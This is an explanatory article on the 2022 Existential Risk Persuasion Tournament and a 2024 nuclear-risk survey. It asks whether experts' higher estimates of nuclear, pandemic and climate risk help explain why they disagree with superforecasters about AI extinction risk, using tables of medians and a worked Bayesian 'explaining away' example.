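# Do experts' higher estimates of nuclear, biological and climate risk explain why they differ from superforecasters on AI?

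## What was measured, and who were the experts and superforecasters?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances that artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the tournament in 2022. In its best-known result, the AI experts gave odds of AI-caused human extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Experts on nuclear war and engineered pandemics also tended to rate the dangers in their own fields higher than the superforecasters did, so the AI gap may be one case of a wider pattern. It may not need an explanation specific to AI, such as that only people close to the technology understand what it could become, or that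 people who enter the field are unusually afraid of it.

### Superforecasters

A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The term came out of a four-year tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they picked the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, had them work together in teams, and won easily, even against the intelligence agency's own analysts. Tetlock later became FRI's president.

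That record covers questions that resolve within about two years, meaning that the answer becomes known and forecasts can be scored against it. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director gave the examples of who will win a foreign election, what the price of gold will be, and whether a certain country will see protests.

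The XPT asked superforecasters about periods of up to seventy-eight years, where their earlier record covered about two, and about much smaller probabilities. Karger pointed out that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Someone can be excellent at telling 40% from 60% and have no practice at telling 1% from 0.01%. It is also hard to find out who can make that finer distinction. If a hundred people forecast an event with a one-in-a-billion chance, the event will almost certainly not happen, and the person who answered 1% will look about as good as the person who answered one in a million. Superforecasters' good record therefore doesn't cover extinction, and nobody else has a record on it either.

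### Three kinds of expert

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT's forecasts to estimate the danger of future biological catastrophes, describes the experts as typically working on these subjects in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. All of them volunteered for an exercise that took months, so they are a convenience sample of their professions. FRI recruited more AI experts than experts in most other fields because more of its questions were about AI. Karger said there were only about ten nuclear experts.

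FRI groups the experts by how their field relates to the question. A domain expert forecasts a risk in their own field, and a non-domain expert forecasts one outside it, so an AI researcher counts as a domain expert on the AI questions and a non-domain expert on the nuclear ones. General x-risk (existential risk) experts, the third group, study threats to humanity as a whole rather than one particular threat.

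The same superforecasters answered the AI and nuclear questions, but the AI experts and the nuclear experts were different people. Differences between the two groups of experts, as well as between the subjects, can therefore explain why the gap between experts and superforecasters is not the same for AI as for nuclear war.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. There were 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about existential risks, mostly for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as spending on AI training.

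Forecasters went through four stages. They first made their forecasts privately. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from all the fields. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, mostly in writing on an online platform. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage, FRI collected written reasons along with the numbers, for a total of more than five million words.

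The "persuasion" in the tournament's name refers to its cash prizes, which FRI paid to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

Accuracy was harder to reward. For the short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and tied them to a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The standard example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. A person who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. But the incentive is weak for rare events. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a tiny difference even though one forecast is ten times the other.

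The outcomes for 2100 won't be known in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so FRI used reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out the idea in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a few months before the tournament. In the basic version, the organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, which allows scoring within days. Forecasters who cannot confer with the other team have to work out what careful people would conclude from the same evidence, and the most reliable way to do that is to study the evidence and reach their own conclusion. The designers want an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their answer alone) where everyone reports an honest best guess. But there are also equilibria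 in which everyone colludes, or in which everyone writes down a number with little thought because they expect the others to do the same, so the method needs ground rules that make such strategies impractical.

There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500, forecast short-run questions. One group simply gave forecasts, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. This supports the method on questions where superforecasters are known to be good. It is weaker evidence for questions about 2100, because if the people being predicted share an error, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for reproducing it. Karger accepted that the method depends on whose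 views forecasters have to predict. Someone guessing what a random New Yorker thinks about a very complex topic, for example, might do best to answer 50%.

For each long-run risk question, XPT participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They were paid for accurately predicting the two groups' answers, but not for the accuracy of their own forecasts, which are FRI's headline figures.

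### The definitions and the medians

FRI spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to human extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years. Extinction means that humanity dies out or that the world population falls below 5,000. A war or pandemic that killed 90% of people would therefore be a catastrophe but fall far short of extinction.

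The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports each group's median, the forecast with half the group above it and half below. Using the median instead of the mean can make a large difference when probabilities are small. Suppose ten people say 0.1% and an eleventh says 50%. The mean is about 4.6%, which is not close to anyone's forecast, while the median is 0.1%. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the questions that have since resolved, the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. However, a median does not show the spread inside a group, including any minority that is very worried.

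The table gives the medians for 2100. The gap ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median for the same question.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
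| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |

The word "experts" refers to different people in different rows. On the AI questions it means the AI experts, and on the questions about any cause it means all the experts in the tournament, since no one specializes in every cause. Subtracting the 3% from the 6% therefore does not give the experts' estimate for everything other than AI. Medians do not add up that way even within a single group.

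Both groups were pessimistic by ordinary standards. Even the superforecasters put a 9% chance on a catastrophe, from any cause, that kills at least 800 million people within five years at some point this century. The groups differed more on extinction, where the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', than on catastrophe, where it was about double.

Figures as small as 0.38% may depend partly on how the question is asked. In a separate FRI survey of several hundred members of the public, the median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. FRI then asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten examples of low-probability events with their true odds. Their medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause. When FRI later removed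 the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, so part of the fall seems to come from people picking a number to mean "very unlikely" rather than making a considered estimate. As of the September 2024 interview, FRI had not tried this with superforecasters or experts. They are more used to probabilities than the public is, so their estimates would probably move less, but they could still fall a lot. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the levels because both answered the same questions in the same format, though it would still mislead if one group handled small percentages better than the other.

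### How little the two sides moved

Over months of argument, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on AI extinction by 2100 narrowed somewhat, as it should have if it came from facts that only one side knew. In the private first stage, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger did not want to rely on even this narrowing. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they were not after months of discussion. News during the tournament may also have changed people's forecasts, and more experts than superforecasters dropped out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*,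 from July 2023, concluded that few minds had changed, even among the most active participants.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger, who read along as it happened, remembered an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence at all, and they got no further. In other threads, people pointed out considerations that the other side had missed, and forecasts changed.

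Poor debate is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, which persisted when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again under better conditions. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These figures are not exactly comparable with the XPT's, because existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, understood each other's arguments by the end, but neither side changed its view substantially. They also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would narrow the disagreement, and the best one they found would close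 the gap by only about one percentage point in expectation.

The XPT's figures all date from 2022. Forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October of that year, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they may not match what either group would say now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who were asked about catastrophes at the same 10% threshold, both from any source and from AI in particular. The 2022 numbers are still useful for comparing one risk with another, because they were all collected in the same tournament at the same time.

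*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that specialists were more pessimistic than generalists, "especially on long-run threats posed by artificial intelligence". Karger and colleagues consider the participants' failure to converge puzzling if they were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions so distant that nobody had to fear being shown wrong.

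## Why would a gap on nuclear war or pandemics bear on the gap on AI?

That explanation isn't specific to AI. People can look for confirmation of their beliefs on any subject, and someone who forecasts a nuclear war by 2100 doesn't have to fear being shown wrong either. Karger and colleagues support the explanation with evidence about AI. The participants most convinced of the danger made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. But if a lack of feedback lets such views go unchecked, it should do so for other distant dangers too.

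Other explanations depend on AI itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. It is tempting to extend this to superforecasters and say that their estimates are low because they don't know the arguments. But ignorance of AI safety cannot lower anyone's estimate of a nuclear war. If superforecasters also come out below the experts there, something else must be responsible, and it may affect their AI forecasts as well. In steps, the argument is:

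1. Experts gave higher odds of an AI disaster than superforecasters did.
2. A cause that exists only in AI can produce a gap on AI, but not on nuclear war or pandemics.
3. Experts also gave higher odds on nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so some other cause produced those gaps.
4. If that other cause also operates when people forecast AI, it could produce some or all of the AI gap. The AI gap is then weaker evidence for a cause specific to AI.

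Most of the difficulties arise in the fourth step, which is a judgement about probability. But the second step has an exception, because a belief about AI can affect forecasts of other dangers if AI makes those dangers worse. For example, someone who expects AI to help terrorists design a virus will rate engineered pandemics higher. Karger raised this possibility in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. It would help explain why tournament participants with higher estimates for AI risk also tended to have higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

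Clancy avoided this problem by looking at dangers that AI can hardly affect. The XPT asked for the chance that a natural cause, such as an asteroid, a solar flare or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humans within five years. The third of participants most worried about AI put this at 0.14% by 2100, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Clancy took the difference as a sign of bias, with some people too pessimistic or too optimistic about catastrophes in general. Karger suggested instead that people may disagree about how fragile the world is, which fits the figures equally well. Two people who agree on how often large asteroids strike the Earth could still disagree about how many people would starve afterwards.

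Clancy compared worried participants with unworried ones, whichever group they belonged to. The pattern is less regular between experts and superforecasters. Karger thought before the tournament that experts might be more concerned about everything, yet the two groups gave almost identical forecasts of extinction from natural causes. Forecasters can estimate the rate of those risks from a record going back millions of years. If the gaps have a general cause, it may matter only where people have to rely mostly on their own judgement.

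### Four explanations

The AI-specific explanation is that the gap comes from something about AI, AI knowledge or AI experts, so there should be no gap on other risks. Either side could be right, since AI experts may understand something that superforecasters have missed, or may be unusually impressed by their own technology. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned experts and sceptics together in its later project, many of their disagreements were specific to AI. For example, they disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction.

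According to the specialist explanation, specialists in any field rate its dangers higher than outsiders do. They may know of more ways things can go wrong, or they may have spent so long studying the worst cases that those cases seem likely. Either way, a nuclear specialist would be unusually worried about nuclear war but not about AI.

The expert-group explanation is that the people who signed up as experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were more worried about every risk, whatever their field. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed to one possible reason in the full tournament report: about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a major concern. One commenter suggested personality as another reason. Spending months debating existential risk with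 strangers is a more unusual choice for a working expert than for someone whose hobby is forecasting, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter saw some support for this in the dropout rates, which were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

Under the superforecaster explanation, superforecasters are the unusual group, because they give low odds to all rare disasters. Their forecasting habits may be the reason. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use in forecasting. These habits work well for questions about next year's elections, but they would also lower a forecast of any disaster that has never happened, whether or not it involved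 AI. The institute listed as an open question whether the same difference over theoretical arguments would appear in other debates.

Three comparisons can help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | AI against other risks | Domain against non-domain experts | Both groups against the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | A gap on AI only | AI experts may stand out on AI; no difference on other risks | One group is out of line with the public on AI only |
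| Specialist | A gap in every field that has specialists | Domain experts are higher, and which experts those are changes with the subject | Domain experts are above the public; superforecasters are close to it |
| Expert-group | A gap on every risk | No difference | All experts are above the public; superforecasters are close to it |
| Superforecaster | A gap on every risk | No difference | Superforecasters are below the public; experts are close to it |

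A gap on other risks counts against the AI-specific explanation, at least as a complete account, but it fits the other three equally well. Comparing domain with non-domain experts tests the specialist explanation. If nuclear specialists are no more worried about nuclear war than AI researchers are, knowledge of the subject isn't raising the estimates. Telling the expert-group and superforecaster explanations apart would still require a third group, to see which side is unusual.

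The public is a poor third group for comparison because its answers depend heavily on how FRI asked the question. Its first median for AI extinction was closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters', which fits the superforecaster explanation, but it fell far below both after FRI showed people the odds of other rare events. The commenter who raised personality proposed a better comparison, which is to recruit academics who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is about as valuable as the experts', and put them through the same tournament.

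### A small probability example

Suppose the AI gap has two possible causes. One is a general cause G, such as a tendency of superforecasters to give low odds to every disaster, and the other is an AI-specific cause S, such as a lack of AI knowledge. Either alone would produce the gap, and there would be no gap if neither were present. Suppose also that, before we look at any forecasts, each has a probability of 0.5 and the two are independent, so learning whether one is present doesn't change the probability of the other.

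There are four possible cases, each with a starting probability of 0.25. Seeing the AI gap rules out the case in which neither cause is present. The other three now have a probability of one third each. S is present in two of them, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

Now suppose that a gap on nuclear war also appears. Let this have a probability of 0.9 if G is present and 0.2 if it is not, since nuclear war might have some cause of disagreement of its own. S makes no difference to nuclear forecasts. Weighting each case by how well it predicted the nuclear gap gives:

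P(S | both gaps) = (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.275 / 0.5 = 0.55

| | At the start | After the AI gap | After the nuclear gap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both G and S | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| S only | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| G only | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total probability of S | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Total probability of G | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

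The AI gap had raised the probability of S by 17 percentage points, and the nuclear gap lowers it by about 12. Statisticians call this "explaining away". When there is good evidence for one sufficient cause of an effect, the effect is weaker evidence for another cause.

But S does not fall below its starting point. Even if the nuclear gap proved G, S would only return to 0.5, because G would have produced the AI gap anyway and the AI gap would not be evidence for or against S. Any other evidence for S is unaffected. Someone with independent reasons to start S at 0.8 would raise it to 0.89 after seeing the AI gap, then lower it to 0.83 after seeing the nuclear gap.

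If the experts and superforecasters had agreed about nuclear war, S would instead have risen from 0.67 to 0.90, because G would have become an unlikely explanation for any gap between them.

G and S can both be true, since superforecasters could be too relaxed about disasters in general and also poorly informed about AI. If we wrongly assumed that only one could be true, the same nuclear gap would cut the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.18, and the general pattern would look like strong evidence against anything specific to AI.

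### Where the argument can fail

The example treats a gap as either present or absent, but real gaps vary in size, and more than one cause can contribute to them. Suppose a general cause doubles the experts' estimates relative to the superforecasters' on every risk, and an AI-specific cause multiplies the difference by four on AI alone. The ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' would then be 2 on nuclear war and 8 on AI. Someone who noticed only that experts were higher on both would attribute the whole AI gap to the general cause, even though the AI-specific cause contributed more. The example can account for size if S always produces an AI gap as large as the real one but G alone does so only three times in ten. The probability of S then ends at 0.80 instead of 0.55. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the AI gap is larger than the others.

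Gaps of the same size can also have different causes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that uncertainty about the effects of nuclear winter was a major source of disagreement over nuclear extinction. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. This dispute has no counterpart in AI, so if it produced the whole nuclear gap, the resemblance to the AI gap would be a coincidence. In the example, that possibility raises the chance of a nuclear gap without G. If that chance is 0.6 instead of 0.2, S falls only to about 0.63, so the nuclear gap removes very little of its support.

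Still, the same habit of mind may lead to disagreements in different fields, even when people give different reasons in each. For example, a forecaster who distrusts long theoretical arguments has reason to discount both AI takeover and nuclear winter, since nobody has tested a nuclear winter model against a real nuclear war.

A general gap also doesn't show which group is wrong. Specialists might be right in every field, nuclear specialists because they know how a crisis escalates and AI specialists because they know how the systems behave. The specialist explanation would then be true of the AI gap, but the experts' estimates would still be the ones to believe.

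Clancy took the opposite view and put the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four. He argued that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them and become experts, but saw no reason why people who are too optimistic about them should do well in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters also find out when they were too optimistic, while experts may never get that kind of correction.

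The point about selection is plausible, but selection may also have made the gap among participants smaller than the gap between experts and superforecasters in general. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and he noted that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the dangers to spend months forecasting them. The point about feedback is weaker, because forecasters get little feedback on their forecasts of rare disasters.

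Clancy also relied on the participants' predictions of each other's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. He inferred that the people who best understood the opposing arguments were the less worried ones. But people often assume that others think roughly as they do, which would make anyone with an extreme view predict badly, whether or not the view is correct. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Clancy's.

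The forecasts whose outcomes are now known do not settle which group is right about existential risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about that risk.

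## How far apart were the two groups on nuclear war?

In the XPT, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, twice the superforecasters' 4%. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. These are medians from the end of the tournament, after participants had debated. The Forecasting Research Institute also published medians for earlier dates and for a single nuclear attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

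| Outcome | By | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters | Gap ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.83% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.001% | 20 | 0.02 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.12% | 0.01% | 12 | 0.11 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
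| Attack killing over 1,000 | 2024 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Attack killing over 1,000 | 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons" rather than nuclear war in its questions on catastrophe and extinction. Forecasters therefore didn't have to decide what counts as a war, and a nuclear attack by terrorists would also count.

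Only 13 nuclear experts answered these two questions, compared with 88 superforecasters, so the experts' median could have been very different with a slightly different set of volunteers. Their median for catastrophe is about twice the superforecasters' at every date, but the same 13 experts forecast every date, so the later dates add little confirmation. Experts from other fields also gave a median of 8% for catastrophe by 2100.

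For 2100, the superforecasters' median forecast for nuclear extinction was about 1/54 of their median for nuclear catastrophe, while the experts' was about 1/15. So the experts seem to have thought it nearly four times as likely that a nuclear catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone. This comparison is rough, because the same person need not have given the median forecast on both questions. FRI suggested that the groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

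The ratio of 20 for extinction by 2030 is the largest in the table and probably the least reliable. It compares one in 5,000 with one in 100,000, and nobody has shown that people can tell such chances apart.

### Smaller attacks and the spread of weapons

For events by 2030, the gap ratio is 1.1 for a nuclear attack that kills more than 1,000 people, 2 for a nuclear catastrophe and 20 for extinction from nuclear war. The groups seem to have agreed about whether someone would use a nuclear weapon but disagreed about how bad things would get afterwards. However, only four nuclear experts and 37 superforecasters received the question about 1,000 deaths, and four experts are too few to support much of a conclusion.

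Another XPT question points the other way. It asked which country or group would be the first, by 2030, to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed adversary or that adversary's treaty ally. The median superforecaster gave a 97.3% chance that nobody would, and the median nuclear expert gave 93.4%. That leaves a 2.7% and a 6.6% chance that someone would, so the experts' figure is 2.4 times as high. The two questions cover different events. A Russian strike that killed thousands of Ukrainians would count only for the question about 1,000 deaths, since Ukraine has neither nuclear weapons nor a treaty alliance with a nuclear state, while a strike on an American warship that killed 200 sailors would count only for the question about first use. Here too there were only four or five nuclear experts, so the XPT results don't show whether the groups agree about small-scale nuclear use.

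The experts gave higher odds than the superforecasters for Russia (1.87% against 1%), India (0.9% against 0.2%) and Pakistan (0.6% against 0.2%). They gave lower odds for Israel (0.043% against 0.1%) and for terrorists and other non-state groups, where the superforecasters' figure of 0.02% was 4,000 times the experts' median.

The superforecasters also expected more nuclear weapons in the world. Their median forecast for 2040 was 13,500 warheads in military stockpiles, against 11,990 for the nuclear experts, and for 2050 they expected eleven nuclear-armed states against the experts' ten. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that superforecasters expected more proliferation and less conflict than experts did. However, the experts' warhead figure comes from one person, and their forecast of nuclear-armed states comes from three, whose median matched the superforecasters' for 2024 and 2030.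 This is weak evidence on its own, but a much larger survey two years later found a similar pattern.

### The 2024 survey

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk. They asked both groups for the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher, at about 800 million deaths. In much smaller surveys from 1988 and 1997, experts put the chance of a nuclear war within fifty years at 29%, and interested non-experts put it at 30%.

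The researchers selected experts more carefully than FRI could in the XPT. They advertised through professional bodies such as the European Leadership Network and the Pacific Forum, searched the staff pages of relevant organisations and the author lists of reports, and emailed 514 specialists directly. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who shared their views on nuclear risk and two who did not. Experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 met that standard and 110 completed the main survey. Most worked at universities or think tanks. Few came from government, and very few came from eastern Europe, east Asia or the Middle East.

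This study used two surveys instead of a tournament. Participants completed the first between March and May 2024 and the second, on policies, between June and August. The median expert spent about 7.5 hours on the two, and the median superforecaster about 13. In addition, 401 members of the public from FRI's earlier studies answered a shorter version.

| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of forecasts | Standard deviation |
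|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 18.4 points |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 5.3 points |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 24.9 points |

The gap ratio is 5, and with 110 experts it no longer depends on a few volunteers. The two groups' estimates still overlapped considerably. About a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, no higher than the median superforecaster. Another quarter gave 18.5% or more, and few superforecasters gave estimates near that level. The public gave higher estimates than either group, although FRI's earlier experiments showed that the public's answers to such questions change easily.

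The ratio of 5 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the groups disagree mainly about nuclear winter. Strikes on several large cities could kill 10 million people without any effect on the climate. If the XPT's pattern had held, with a small gap for small attacks and a large one for extinction, the ratio at 10 million deaths should have been between 1.1 and 2.

A later article version of the study reports the same medians of 5% and 1%. Its abstract appears in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), the notice of a seminar that Alexander Sorg gave that October. The article uses the same two-part survey, so it is not a second measurement.

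### Where the difference came from

Williams and colleagues also asked about events before 2030 that might lead to a nuclear war. Each conflict in the table must kill more than 500 people in a calendar year. An inadvertent detonation is one in which a state wrongly believes it is under attack and fires back.

| Event before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
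| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
| Deliberate detonation, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

The experts gave higher odds than the superforecasters for every kind of detonation and conflict in the table, and the ratios were largest for accidents and false alarms. The superforecasters gave higher odds for new nuclear states, as they had in the XPT. They thought it five times as likely as the experts did that some country other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons. This matters for the superforecaster explanation because superforecasters evidently do not give low odds to every unusual and unwelcome event, although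 a new nuclear state is not itself a disaster.

General pessimism among the experts doesn't explain the difference well either, because they also gave higher odds to some changes they wanted. The median expert thought a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states was 15% likely to go ahead, while the median superforecaster thought it was 10% likely. They put the chance that each of those states would review its safeguards against accidental or mistaken launches at 15% and 7%, respectively. The median expert also expected each policy to reduce the risk more than the median superforecaster did.

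The experts' greater fear of a nuclear catastrophe seems to come at most partly from expecting more wars. Participants also estimated how much each of several events would raise the risk of 10 million deaths by 2045. For a conflict between Russia and the United States, the median expert multiplied the risk by 3.1 and the median superforecaster by 2.8. Applied to the groups' median estimates of that risk, 5% and 1%, those multipliers give roughly 15% and 3%. So even if everyone knew that Russian and American forces would fight, the experts would still put the risk about five times as high. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about what would happen after a war began.

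### Which participants gave high estimates?

Very little about the experts predicted their estimates. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference by age or years of experience. If knowledge of nuclear weapons makes people more worried, we might expect specialists with thirty years of experience to be more worried than those with five. But everyone in the sample had already met a minimum requirement, so the comparison can't show how the first few years affect estimates, or what sort of person enters the field. Experts with government affiliations tended to give lower estimates, and those in advocacy organisations higher ones, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

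The experts and superforecasters held similar views on nuclear strategy. Participants chose the statements closest to their own opinions on whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation, whether the world should aim for total disarmament, and whether nuclear energy helps weapons spread. The groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any of the four questions. Experts who thought deterrence fragile and escalation very likely had higher median forecasts of catastrophe, while superforecasters who thought so had lower ones. Neither pattern was statistically significant. Since the two groups had similar views on deterrence but their forecasts differed by a factor of five, disagreement about nuclear strategy is unlikely to explain the gap.

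The survey also allowed a small test of the specialist explanation within the nuclear field. Each expert chose a region to answer detailed questions about, and everyone estimated how likely each region was to be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred. If specialists overrate (or better understand) the dangers they study, Korea specialists should give Korea a larger share than other nuclear experts do. The 15 experts who chose the Korean Peninsula gave it a median of 28%, against 20% among the others, a statistically significant difference. The corresponding medians were 25% and 20% for Russia and NATO, and 15% and 10% for China and the United States, but these differences could be due to chance. For India and Pakistan, both medians were 15%. Specialists may give their own region a larger share, but any such effect is far smaller than the fivefold gap between experts and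 superforecasters.

The clearest predictor of an expert's forecast was how well they knew their colleagues' opinions. For reciprocal scoring, participants predicted the median expert's forecast of catastrophe. The third of experts who did this worst had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. Clancy found a similar pattern in the XPT, and the same objection applies here: people tend to expect others to share their views. Measuring errors in percentage points could add to the effect. With a true median of 5%, a guess can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so the more worried experts would rank as the worst predictors even if both sides made the same kind of mistake.

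Participants also guessed what the median expert would say about events before 2030. The experts who were better at this tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe, the opposite of the earlier result. So the nuclear survey offers no consistent sign that better-informed experts give lower estimates of catastrophe.

The superforecasters predicted the experts' median forecast of catastrophe better than the experts themselves did. They gave a much lower number even though they knew roughly how worried the experts were, so ignorance of the other side's conclusion doesn't explain the disagreement.

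### Comparing the 2022 and 2024 figures

The superforecasters' forecasts in the two studies are inconsistent. In 2022, their median forecast was a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, it was a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045. The second event should be much more likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million.

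The shorter period explains only some of this. Williams and colleagues convert the 2022 figure to about 0.063% a year, or 1.3% over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045. The 2022 superforecasters therefore gave the far worse event a higher chance than the 2024 superforecasters gave the milder one. The experts' medians are in the right order, with the worse event less likely. The 2022 experts' 3.4% by 2050 works out at about 2.5% over 21 years, half the 5% that the 2024 experts gave the milder event.

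The XPT and the 2024 survey may have involved different superforecasters, so no one was necessarily inconsistent. Half of the 41 in 2024 gave estimates between 0.15% and 2.3%, so another 41 could well have produced a somewhat higher median. Those in the XPT had also spent months discussing human extinction in teams, while those in 2024 filled in a survey alone.

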